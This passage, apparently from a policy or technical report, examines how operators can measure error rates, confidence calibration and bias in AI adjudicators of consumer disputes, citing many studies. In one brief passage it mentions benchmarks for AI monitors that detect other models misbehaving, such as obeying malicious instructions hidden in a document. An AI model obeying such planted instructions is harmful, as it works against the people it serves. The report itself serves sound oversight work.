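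An AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of errors that the adjudicator makes. Suppose it catches 80% of errors by most adjudicators but only 40% of B's, because B and the reviewer are built on the same underlying model. It would flag 6.7% of B's decisions. If the operator still used the 80% catch rate in the formula, B's estimated error rate would be 4.8% instead of its true 10%, and B would once again look slightly better than A. The operator therefore has to measure the AI reviewer's catch rate separately for each adjudicator, or at least for each underlying model. Using a reviewer from a different supplier may not be enough, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

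ACUS recommends that AI tools support human reviewers without replacing their judgment. In the service with 40 adjudicators, an AI could read every decision and send the most doubtful ones to people for correction, ideally before the deadline for appeals. Human reviewers would separately examine the random sample without seeing the AI's opinion, and the operator would estimate error rates only from that sample.

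With those estimates, the operator can divide reversals per decision by the error rate to find the share of wrong decisions that appeals correct. For A, that is 2.5% divided by 5%, or half. For B, it is 1.0% divided by 10%, so nine in ten of B's wrong decisions were never corrected. The operator should then find out whether B's notices explain how to appeal, whether the reasons it gives make its mistakes hard to spot, and whether an appeal costs more than the typical claim is worth.

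## Whether an adjudicator's stated confidence can be trusted

An AI adjudicator that decides alone usually uses its own stated confidence to choose which cases go to a human, as with the 0.8 threshold in *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)*. If that confidence is too high, wrong decisions go out without human review, and if it is too low, people spend time reviewing cases the adjudicator had right.

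Any confidence threshold for deciding cases without human review implies a view of how much an error costs relative to a review. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) calculates that an automatic decision is worth the risk when confidence exceeds 1 − *R*/*E*, where *R* is the cost of a human review and *E* the cost of a wrong decision. A threshold of 0.8 therefore implies that an error costs five times as much as a review. If a review costs $200, the threshold should be 0.8 when an error costs $1,000 and 0.98 when it costs $10,000. The calculation assumes that the human gets the case right and that decisions made with 0.8 confidence are correct 80% of the time.

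The design sketch also calls for a confidence level for each disputed fact and treats a fact below 0.7 as not established. This seems to raise the burden of proof. Under the ordinary civil standard, which the sketch allows a rule set to adopt, a party proves a fact by showing that it is more likely true than not. A customer whose account of a missing parcel is 65% likely to be true should win on that point under the civil standard, but would lose under the 0.7 rule. Confidence in each fact also differs from confidence in the outcome. If a claim depends on three independent facts, each 80% likely, the chance that all three are true is about 51% (0.8³).

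### Passing the test and still misleading

An adjudicator is calibrated if a share *p* of the decisions it issues with confidence *p* are correct. To check this, an operator takes decisions whose correct outcomes are known, sorts them into bins by confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots these bins as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The points lie on the diagonal if the adjudicator is calibrated and below it if the adjudicator is overconfident.

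The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (*nᵢ*/*n*) × |*aᵢ* − *cᵢ*|

Here *nᵢ* is the number of decisions in bin *i*, *n* is the total, *aᵢ* is the bin's accuracy and *cᵢ* its average confidence. The sketch calls for recalibration when the ECE exceeds 0.1.

Suppose an operator checks 200 decisions and finds the following.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Gap | Who decides |
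|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.10 | AI alone |
| 0.7 | 100 | 65 | 0.05 | Human, after escalation |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.075, so the adjudicator passes. But the 100 cases that no human reviewed contain 20 errors, when a confidence of 0.9 implies about 10. If that confidence were accurate, chance would produce 20 or more errors in only about one in 500 such samples. The ECE looks acceptable because it averages in the smaller gap at 0.7, where a human decides anyway. An operator who cares about unreviewed errors should measure their rate directly.

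The Brier score works decision by decision:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pⱼ* − *yⱼ*)²

The Brier score is the mean of (*pⱼ* − *yⱼ*)² over all decisions, where *pⱼ* is the stated confidence in decision *j* and *yⱼ* is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and accurate probabilities give the lowest score on average. The adjudicator in the example scores 0.200. If it had stated its overall accuracy, 0.725, for every decision, it would have scored 0.199 with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence would have been useless for choosing which cases to escalate.

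Confidence therefore also has to be higher on right decisions than on wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and the adjudicator in the example scores only 0.59.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. An operator can read the probability of "customer" or "seller" when the model names the winner. But if the model has already written out its reasons, they have usually settled the answer by then. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that many commercial models do not expose these probabilities, and that the probabilities rise above 0.999 when the model must answer in a fixed data format.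 In three Qwen3.5 models, they tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

The operator can instead ask the model to state a number. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of answers, with a model estimating the probability that answer A was better.

| Range of the estimate | Stated number: average | A was better | Token probability: average | A was better |
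|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The stated confidences were off by 0.12 on average across the five ranges, compared with 0.27 for the token probabilities. They were still unreliable in the middle, where A was better less often when the stated confidence was 0.69 than when it was 0.43.

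An operator can't infer good calibration from good accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some practically unanswerable. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better, and five models did worse. The two best models scored 0.103, and one of them answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. A human volunteer with a minute per question and internet access scored almost as well, at 0.105, but answered only 70.5% correctly.

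A third method is to run the same case several times and count how often the model reaches the same outcome. This needs no special access, but ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and they measure consistency rather than correctness. GPT-5 chose the same state's law in every run of each version of the car accident case, and it would have looked just as certain if its choice had been wrong according to the experimenters' answer key.

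Some newer models return probabilities instead of text. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that TypeSafe released the first of these "decision models", Jev, in September 2026. TypeSafe trains Jev so that its probabilities match outcomes, which makes it a good test of how far calibration carries over to new work.

### Adjusting the number

If the stated confidence is inaccurate, the operator can learn a correction from decisions with known outcomes. The design sketch lists three methods, two of which adjust the log-odds of the confidence, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and convert the result back to a probability with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

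- Temperature scaling replaces *p* with σ(logit(*p*)/*T*). A temperature *T* above 1 pulls every figure towards 0.5, which helps an overconfident adjudicator.
- Platt scaling uses σ(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b*), so it can also shift all the figures up or down.
- Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy seen around that level, merging neighbouring levels wherever accuracy would otherwise fall as confidence rises. It is more flexible but usually needs more labelled decisions.

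The temperature that best fits the 200 decisions above is about 1.54. Recalibrating with it lowers a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.81 and one of 0.7 to 0.63, close to the true accuracies of 80% and 65%. But 0.81 is still above the threshold, so the same 100 decisions go out unreviewed and the same 20 of them are wrong.

Temperature scaling never changes which of two cases has the higher confidence, and neither does Platt scaling if *a* is positive. An operator who uses confidence only to decide which cases to escalate, and who has enough labelled decisions, could therefore keep the raw figures and look for the threshold above which errors are rare enough. Recalibration matters more when one threshold applies to 40 different adjudicators, or when the parties will read the figure.

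### One threshold for different kinds of dispute

An adjudicator can be well calibrated on one caseload and poorly calibrated on another. Suppose that when it states a confidence of 0.9, it is right in 98% of disputes about late delivery and 82% of disputes about faulty goods. With equal numbers of each, it is right 90% of the time overall and appears perfectly calibrated at that confidence level.

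Jev shows this pattern. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 44 benchmarks for detecting misbehaviour by other AI models, such as obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Jev's ECE was 0.047 with the benchmarks pooled, well below the sketch's trigger, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168. Some of that is noise. Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to an ECE, and with only about 160 items per benchmark on average, even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median of 0.074. But on 24 of the 31 benchmarks in this comparison, the error was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

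The main cause was that Jev's average probability differed from the actual frequency of misbehaviour, typically by about 12 percentage points. Jev still ranked cases well, so its probabilities were useful for finding doubtful cases even where they were inaccurate. When Guo and colleagues kept only the more confident half of its decisions, median accuracy rose from 79.3% to 93.3%.

The right threshold can therefore vary widely between tasks. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Jev judge first and passed its less confident verdicts to GPT-6, a stronger and much more expensive model. They looked for the cheapest threshold that kept accuracy within half a point of GPT-6's. Ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers needed no escalation. Checking answers against evidence needed a threshold of 0.8, which escalated 11% of cases. Hard questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics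 and code needed 0.99, which escalated 90%. Temperature scaling fitted on small samples improved Jev's probabilities for the evidence checks but made them worse for the other two tasks.

In the test closest to adjudication, Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, gave two models the facts of 200 real cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In half of them, the court had found that a state violated someone's rights. The ECE was 0.158 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.205 for GPT-5.5, both above the sketch's trigger. Combining the evidence with a formula raised the ECE to about 0.46, because the formula used the full dataset's 90% violation rate instead of the sample's 50%. A dispute service could make the same mistake by calibrating an adjudicator on cases that customers usually win and then using it on cases they usually lose.

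A few labelled cases from the new task help to correct a judge's stated confidence. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted corrections for eight small judge models on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summaries. Platt scaling carried over in this way worsened the Brier score in 34% of transfers, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task worsened it in 9%. Temperature scaling also lowered the average expected calibration error from 0.393 to 0.254, which was still too high to certify the judges.

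### Confident mistakes

Escalation works only if the adjudicator reports low confidence when it is wrong, and a well-written argument can make it confident in a wrong verdict. Li and colleagues found that 7.9% of Jev's verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong when the worse of two answers was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. This could favor companies in disputes with customers, because a company is more likely to have a lawyer who writes long, tidy submissions.

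Swapping the order of the evidence, as in an admission test, can expose some of these mistakes without an answer key, because if the winner changes, one of the two decisions must be wrong. Li and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 1,850 pairs. Jev changed its verdict on 95 pairs, and its initial confidence had been at least 0.9 on only three of those. Gemini 3 Flash's initial confidence had been that high on 64% of the verdicts it changed. Flagging verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would therefore have caught nearly all of Jev's unstable verdicts but missed most of Gemini's.

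If an adjudicator has to pick one of two winners, its answer can also hide that the file is incomplete. Demir took 5,314 passages from US court opinions and asked models which of several statements described what a cited case had held. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right statement with a wrong one and offered "none of these" as an option. Six text-generating models picked a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those passages. Jev did so in 30%, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the passages where the right statement was present. An adjudicator should have a similar option for incomplete files, such as those where neither party has submitted the contract, and its admission test should include such files.

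The precedents an adjudicator receives can also affect its accuracy. *DA-RAC* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding irrelevant examples cut a judge model's accuracy from 70% to 52%. This is weak evidence, because the test had only 50 cases and the same option was correct in all of them. The paper's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.084 is for a score computed from the retrieved examples rather than for the judge's confidence in its own verdict. An operator should ask which score a supplier's ECE refers to.

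### Who decides which decisions were right

All of these checks except the swapped order require knowing the right outcome. The design sketch allows operators to validate calibration with the results of appeals, which could hide the problem in the 200-decision example. If parties appeal half of the 20 wrong decisions made at 0.9 confidence and the operator counts everything else as right, it will find ten errors, the number expected at that confidence. If it counts only appealed decisions, and parties also appeal three of the 80 right ones, ten of the 13 will be wrong and the adjudicator will appear much less accurate than it is.

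A random audit avoids this selection if it includes decisions above the threshold. The human rulings on escalated cases cannot replace it, because they cover only cases where the adjudicator was unsure.

Mistakes in the answer key can change which model looks better. On the evidence checks, Jev had a better Brier score than GPT-6 (0.196 against 0.213). Li and colleagues then had a person recheck disputed labels in a subset of 240 answers. On the corrected subset, GPT-6 was clearly ahead (0.032 against 0.062). Of 26 rechecked answers where the answer key had marked both models wrong, 24 had labels that the evidence did not support.

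Experts disagree on hard cases, so an adjudicator that seems miscalibrated on them may not be making a mistake. Suppose three out of five experts would find for the customer, and the adjudicator does so with confidence 0.6. If the answer key records only the majority view, the adjudicator will be marked right every time in cases like this, so it will look underconfident and recalibration will push its 0.6 towards 1. The operator can avoid this by keeping all five votes and comparing the adjudicator's confidence with the share of experts who agree with it. A confidence of 0.9 then means that nine in ten such experts would agree, which is a weaker claim than being right 90% of the time. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which calibrates a judge model separately for different groups of cases, cautions that the method inherits the limitations of the human labels it learns from.

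### What a certificate can promise

An operator can reject an adjudicator for a large gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, but can't certify its calibration just because the two match. If average confidence is 90% and accuracy is 75%, the calibration error is at least 15 points. But suppose the adjudicator states 90% confidence in half of its decisions and is right on 70% of them, and states 70% confidence in the other half and is right on 90% of them. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, but every stated confidence is off by 20 points, and the escalation rule sends the more accurate half to humans.

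Afrin and Shihab built a formal test on this principle to check whether a correction learned on one task had failed on another. A rejection is trustworthy, but a judge that passes the test may still be badly calibrated. In simulations based on their real data, the test caught none of the bad corrections with 128 labelled cases and only 13% of them with 1,024.

An operator can instead certify a maximum error rate for decisions that no human reviews. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a formal method in which a judge model withholds uncertain verdicts so that, with a chosen level of confidence, the error rate among the verdicts it issues stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee requires labelled cases drawn from the same population as future cases, so it no longer holds if the mix of disputes changes.

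The operator of the service with 40 adjudicators could audit 200 random decisions that an adjudicator issued above the threshold. If reviewers judge accurately and find at most 12 errors, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such decisions are wrong. An adjudicator with a true error rate of 5% would pass this audit about 80% of the time, while one with an error rate of 20%, like the adjudicator in the example, would almost never pass.

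The operator has to fix the threshold before this audit, because if it tries ten thresholds on the same cases, one may pass by luck. It should also allow for luck when choosing the threshold from a small sample. Li and colleagues estimated that with about 100 labels, picking the cheapest threshold that looked acceptable carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring even a pessimistic estimate to be acceptable cut the risk to about 5%.

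Error limits are hardest to guarantee for rare outcomes. Saka used a simple word-frequency program on 1,000 human rights cases and tried to certify an error rate of at most 5% separately for each predicted outcome. Across 200 random splits of the data, the error rate exceeded that limit 1.5% of the time for the common outcome, a violation, and 46% of the time for the rare one, no violation. The program decided only 14% of cases automatically. It was right in 96.8% of those, while always predicting a violation would have been right in 89.8% of all cases. Much of the difficulty comes from small samples. If an operator audits 25 decisions of a rare kind and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%.

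None of this supports a promise about an individual case. The design sketch requires adjudicators to disclose their confidence in each material finding, but describes the scores as "approximate, not precise probabilities". A customer who loses with a stated confidence of 0.93 will probably take the number literally. It would be more honest to give the audited error rate for disputes of that kind in the decision, with the number of cases it is based on and the date of the audit.

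## How to measure bias when the right outcome is disputed

An adjudicator with a low error rate can still be biased. If it decides 50 of 1,000 cases wrongly, and 45 of those errors favour companies over customers, the customers bear most of the harm. Detecting bias this way requires knowing which decisions were wrong, but reviewers disagree about hard cases and may share the adjudicator's bias. An operator therefore also needs tests that do not depend on knowing who should have won.

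### Three gaps in the operator's records

*AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)* compares how often different groups of parties win, how well the adjudicator's confidence matches its accuracy in their cases, and how often they appeal. The governing body decides which protected characteristics to monitor, such as sex or ethnic origin. An operator can make the same comparisons between groups defined by role, such as first-time and repeat claimants, which it can usually identify from its own files.

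If repeat claimants win 55% of their cases and first-time claimants win 40%, the win-rate gap is 15 percentage points. This measure is less useful for comparing consumers with companies, because they are on opposite sides of the same cases and there is no reason to expect each side to win half. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,000 disputes collected from an online shopping platform, where panels of 17 volunteer jurors had ruled for the seller 62.6% of the time. Buyers had submitted more than twice as much evidence as sellers. Sun and colleagues suggest that sellers, as professionals, knew the platform's conventions better and had evidence that was easier to verify.

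When an adjudicator decides between opposing sides, overall accuracy can hide a bias towards one of them, so it is more informative to check how often the adjudicator recognises the rightful winner on each side. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested three small language models on disputes in which trademark owners complained about people who had registered similar internet domain names. The complainants had won 67% of the cases. The setup that did best across both sides, using Llama 3 8B, matched the actual result 72% of the time but identified only 31% of the respondents' wins. Those figures imply that it identified about 92% of the complainants' wins and favoured the complainant in about 85% of all cases. Another model, Mistral 7B, favoured the complainant in all but two cases. Larger models may do better.

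A calibration gap matters because one confidence threshold usually applies to everyone. Suppose decisions with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right 95% of the time for repeat claimants and 80% of the time for first-time claimants. A rule that lets the AI decide alone at 0.9 would then give first-time claimants four times as many errors per unreviewed case. The operator needs audited decisions from both groups to detect the gap.

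Gaps in appeal rates between groups need to be corrected for how often each group loses, because mostly losers appeal. If one group loses 40 of 100 claims and another loses 70, and both appeal 5% of their losses, the groups file 2 and 3.5 appeals per 100 claims. Dividing appeals by losses removes that gap. Any gap that remains may reflect differences in the money and knowledge needed to appeal.

### Why equal win rates can be the wrong goal

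Suppose 60 of 100 claims from group A deserve to win, and 30 of 100 from group B, perhaps because many people in group A bought from a seller that often fails to deliver. A perfect adjudicator would grant exactly those claims, leaving a gap of 30 percentage points. An adjudicator that gave each group 45 wins would have to reject at least 15 deserving claims from A and grant at least 15 undeserving ones from B, for a total of at least 30 wrong decisions. The minimum is the same for any other equal number of wins between 30 and 60. With 50 wins each, for example, there would be at least 10 errors in A and 20 in B. An operator that looked only at the gap would prefer an adjudicator that grants equal numbers to the perfect one.

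The design sketch tries to avoid the problem by comparing win rates with the rates expected for each group's mix of cases. But expected rates estimated from past decisions carry over any bias of the people who made those decisions. Forecasting from case files is also difficult. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) analysed 102,721 US civil cases and found that those involving corporate parties were among the least predictable. More information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers did little to improve forecasts of unpredictable cases. Expected rates may still be usable, because a group's average win rate can be stable even when its individual cases are hard to forecast. But it is hard to show that one group wins less often because its claims are weaker rather than because of bias.

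Random assignment provides a benchmark without any forecast. In the service with 40 adjudicators, it gives each one a similar mix of cases. Suppose repeat claimants do about 12 points better than first-time claimants with 39 of the adjudicators and 25 points better with the last one. With 500 claims from each group per adjudicator, chance would rarely shift one adjudicator's gap by more than about six points, so differences in the cases are unlikely to explain the extra 13. Either that adjudicator is treating the groups wrongly or the other 39 are, and the operator should read that adjudicator's files. The comparison cannot detect a bias that all 40 share.

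### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

Comparing errors instead of wins correctly shows no bias in a perfect adjudicator, which makes no errors in either group. But when an adjudicator is imperfect and the groups' claims differ in merit, several reasonable definitions of fairness conflict.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied systems that give each person a probability. In adjudication, this would be the probability that a claim deserves to win, so an adjudicator that rejects a claim with 0.9 confidence gives it a score of 0.1. Their three conditions then become:

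- Scores are calibrated within each group, so 70% of claims with a score of 0.7 deserve to win in both A and B.
- Deserving claims have the same average score in both groups.
- Undeserving claims have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three can hold only if both groups have the same share of deserving claims or the system predicts perfectly. The example of 60 and 30 deserving claims shows why. Let *x* be the average score of undeserving claims and *y* the average score of deserving ones, with the same values in both groups. Calibration means that each group's scores add up to its number of deserving claims:

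- Group A: 40*x* + 60*y* = 60
- Group B: 70*x* + 30*y* = 30

For A, *x* = 1.5(1 − *y*), and for B, *x* = 0.43(1 − *y*). Both equations can be true only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the groups had equal numbers of deserving claims, the equations would be identical and have many solutions.

Even if the three conditions hold only approximately, the groups must have nearly equal shares of deserving claims or the predictions must be nearly perfect. The result also applies to human judges, because it does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

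Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions. Let *p* be the share of claims that deserve to win, *v* the share of wins that are deserved, *m* the share of deserving claims that lose, and *u* the share of undeserving claims that win. Then

*u* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *u* must differ too, unless every win is deserved.

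| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving claims that win | 54 of 60 | 27 of 30 |
| Undeserving claims that win | 6 of 40 | 3 of 70 |
| Share of wins that are deserved (*v*) | 90% | 90% |
| Share of deserving claims that lose (*m*) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of undeserving claims that win (*u*) | 15% | 4.3% |

In both groups, deserving claimants have the same chance of winning, and a win is equally likely to be deserved. But a company facing an undeserving claimant is more than three times as likely to lose if the claimant is in group A.

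Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. With those different rates, a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

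An operator therefore has to choose which measures take priority. In a dispute service, equal error rates should probably come first, because error rates describe the risk each party faces. But a service that uses the adjudicator's confidence to decide which cases to escalate cannot simply give up calibration within groups.

Both theorems take the right outcomes as given. Records can eventually show whether police arrested a defendant again, but no comparable record shows whether a customer should have won. If 40 of group B's claims deserve to win but reviewers recognise only 30 of them, an adjudicator that makes the same mistakes will look perfect on every measure while rejecting ten deserving claims. People can also dispute which benchmark to use. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, GPT-5 looks unbiased by the legal standard but too favourable to defendants by the judges' standard.

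### Changing one detail at a time

In a paired test, the operator runs a case file, changes a detail that should not matter, such as a party's name, and runs it again. A different outcome can reveal a mistake even when people dispute which outcome is right. Swapping the order of the evidence can reveal mistakes in the same way.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that prioritise emergency patients, shows how to build the pairs. One version changes a patient's gender and first name together, and another changes only the gender. A third replaces the name with another from the same group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", which helps to separate the group's effect from noise and from the effect of a particular name. The audit excludes conditions such as pregnancy, where a gender swap would be implausible. A dispute service would also need to exclude cases where the changed detail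 is legally relevant.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. If changing a party's name changes the winner in 40 of 1,000 pairs, with 20 changes favouring each name, the adjudicator is unstable but does not favour either name. If 35 of the 40 changes favour one name, a party with that name wins three more cases per 100 than it would with the other.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) ran paired tests on 11 models using invented cases from ten fields. Some pairs changed demographic details such as names. Others changed the source of a claim, for example from a Harvard study to a community college study, or the wording, for example from "95% survived" to "5% died".

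| Share of decisions that changed | Demographic details | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Merits of legal cases | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Average of ten fields | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

The decision also changed in about 5% of control pairs, which differed only in punctuation or a synonym, so the demographic figures give no clear sign of bias. They do not rule it out either, because the insurance figure comes from about 110 pairs and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The larger effect of sources is not necessarily bias, because an expert's qualifications can be a good reason to trust a report.

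Invented cases may also be too simple. When Basu and Chakraborty built 200 demographic pairs from real criminal records, GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of them, compared with 2% of the invented pairs across all fields. The real records may contain more social cues, but the 7.5% rate is not reliably higher than the 5% rate for the control pairs.

One possible remedy is to use the model only to extract the facts and a fixed set of rules to make the decision. This reduced the overall share of changed decisions for seven of nine models, and the median reduction across all nine was 49%, but GPT-5.2's share rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. The method can only be as consistent as the model's extraction of the facts.

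### Evidence from legal decisions and dialect

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger test and found more widespread bias. It varied 65 details about the defendant, victim, court and proceedings in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions. It left out crimes for which a detail was legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in some bribery cases. The analysis compared the prison sentences the models gave for different versions of the same judgment.

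At the lowest randomness setting, changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average, and 14 of 15 models showed statistically significant bias overall. When gender had a significant effect, models were generally more lenient towards women. When household registration had a significant effect, they tended to be harsher on people from rural areas. Research on human judges has found similar patterns. More accurate models were also more biased, perhaps because they had learned more from real judgments, including their biases.

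Those models were poor at sentencing, missing the actual sentence by more than five years on average. The number of statistically significant biases is also a poor measure of their size, because a large test can detect small differences. Still, the contrast with Basu and Chakraborty is useful because a sentence in months can reveal an effect too weak to change a yes-or-no decision. An operator that tests an adjudicator on money claims should compare the sums awarded as well as the winners.

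Dialect may matter more when two parties are compared directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets that expressed the same thing in African American Vernacular English and Standard American English. Three models rated each tweet on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the tweets were presented separately, the models rated the standard versions as more articulate by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations of the paired differences, a moderate effect. When DeepSeek-V3, one of the three, was given both versions together, the effects of dialect on its trait ratings grew by 52% on average.

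The tweets were not legal submissions and the models were not choosing a winner, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But an adjudicator nearly always reads two sides together, often a customer's own words and a company's polished reply, so a test that changes the dialect of a single statement may underestimate the bias in a real dispute. Some of the bias may come from training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language texts than on White Mainstream English ones.

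### What paired tests miss

A party's role is harder to swap than a name. Turning a consumer into a company may change which law applies and who has to prove what, so a different outcome could be correct. An operator can run narrower tests, such as replacing a famous company with an unknown one or adding a note that the claimant has filed 30 earlier disputes.

A test can also change several details of a case at once. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated, the sympathetic defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. The unsympathetic one was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. The judges treated them differently, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of remorse. Varying one detail at a time would separate the two effects.

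Some influences on a model's decision are part of the dispute. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less swayed by prestige than people were, but showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to see people as more moral because they have been wronged. This could help consumers who describe themselves as victims, whatever their names. Companies may benefit from presenting better arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how much an advocate's skill sways a model's legal decisions, and points out that a judge must be persuadable, but not unduly so. Someone has to decide how much persuasion is too much before a paired test can measure this bias.

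The rules themselves can also disadvantage a group. If a service accepts only printed receipts and one group mostly shops at market stalls that do not issue them, an adjudicator will reject claims for those purchases whatever name is on them. Comparing pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's name will therefore not reveal the bias.

Removing names from the files could prevent some bias if the rules do not make identity relevant. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding race and gender to a scenario shifted GPT-4.1's answer by an average of 3.85 in log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50% to 98%. That average counts shifts in either direction, so it does not measure favouritism, but the answers were also systematically more positive for some groups. Even without names, dialect, addresses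 and life stories can reveal who someone is.

### Small groups and missing data

Win-rate gaps are unreliable for small groups. If a group brings 5% of an adjudicator's 1,000 cases, its win rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Across all 40 adjudicators, the group has 2,000 cases and the margin shrinks to about two points, but the result then describes only the adjudicators as a whole. Combining results from adjudicators built on the same model is a reasonable compromise, since those adjudicators probably share many biases. The operator can also include more of the group's cases in the audit.

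The design sketch triggers a review when a gap is statistically significant, which is a poor rule on its own because significance depends partly on the number of cases. A gap of slightly over one percentage point would be significant with 20,000 cases in each of two groups, while a 12-point gap would not be if one group had only 50 cases. The operator should also decide how large a gap must be to matter in practice.

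The operator often does not know which group each party belongs to. A small claims service has no obvious reason to ask about ethnic origin, and some parties would reasonably suspect that their answer could affect the result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act allows some use of such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

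Estimating ethnic origin from surnames and addresses avoids having to ask people, but mistakes can hide a gap between groups. If 20% of the people in each estimated group belong to the other group, and the mistakes are unrelated to who wins, a true gap of ten percentage points in win rates will look like six. Guessing a characteristic that people chose not to disclose may also be intrusive. A voluntary survey is more respectful, but people who lost their cases may be less willing to answer. An independent body could hold the answers separately from the case files and give the operator only group totals, leaving out groups so small that the totals might identify someone.

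Paired tests avoid most of these problems because the operator invents the identities, so it can create as many files as it needs for a rare group without collecting anyone's protected data. Paired tests are therefore probably the best way to test for bias before admission, while monitoring by role is the easiest check afterwards.

### Whether a gap should trigger an inquiry or removal

The design sketch lists decertification, a human audit, suspension and recertification as possible responses to detected bias, but it does not specify which response fits which finding.

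The argument for removing an adjudicator over a gap is that inquiries can drag on while the same people keep losing. The supplier knows the system best and can always suggest another difference between the groups' cases. An operator that depends on companies for business may readily accept such explanations. A fixed limit on the gap would be harder to evade and would give suppliers a strong reason to test for bias early.

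But a limit on win-rate gaps would remove the perfect adjudicator in the example of 60 and 30 deserving claims, and suppliers could keep their certificates by deciding some cases wrongly. Limits on every fairness measure would give the operator grounds to remove almost any adjudicator because, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, any set of scores is open to a reasonable criticism of bias outside narrow cases.

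The response to a gap should therefore depend on what else could explain it. A difference in win rates could come from differences between the cases, so it justifies an inquiry with a deadline, in which the supplier must help explain the gap. A large, consistent difference in paired tests is much stronger evidence of bias, because the cases are otherwise identical. If changing only a name makes a party lose three more cases in every 100, the operator has good reason to suspend the adjudicator at once and remove it if the supplier cannot fix the problem.

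Removing the AI also helps the affected group only if its replacement is fairer. Ho and colleagues argue that agencies need benchmarks to tell whether a human or an automated system is more likely to wrongly deny someone a benefit. The same comparison is possible for bias. The operator could test human adjudicators on a sample of the paired files, showing each person only one version of each pair, before sending them the AI's cases.

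## Where to set the pass mark

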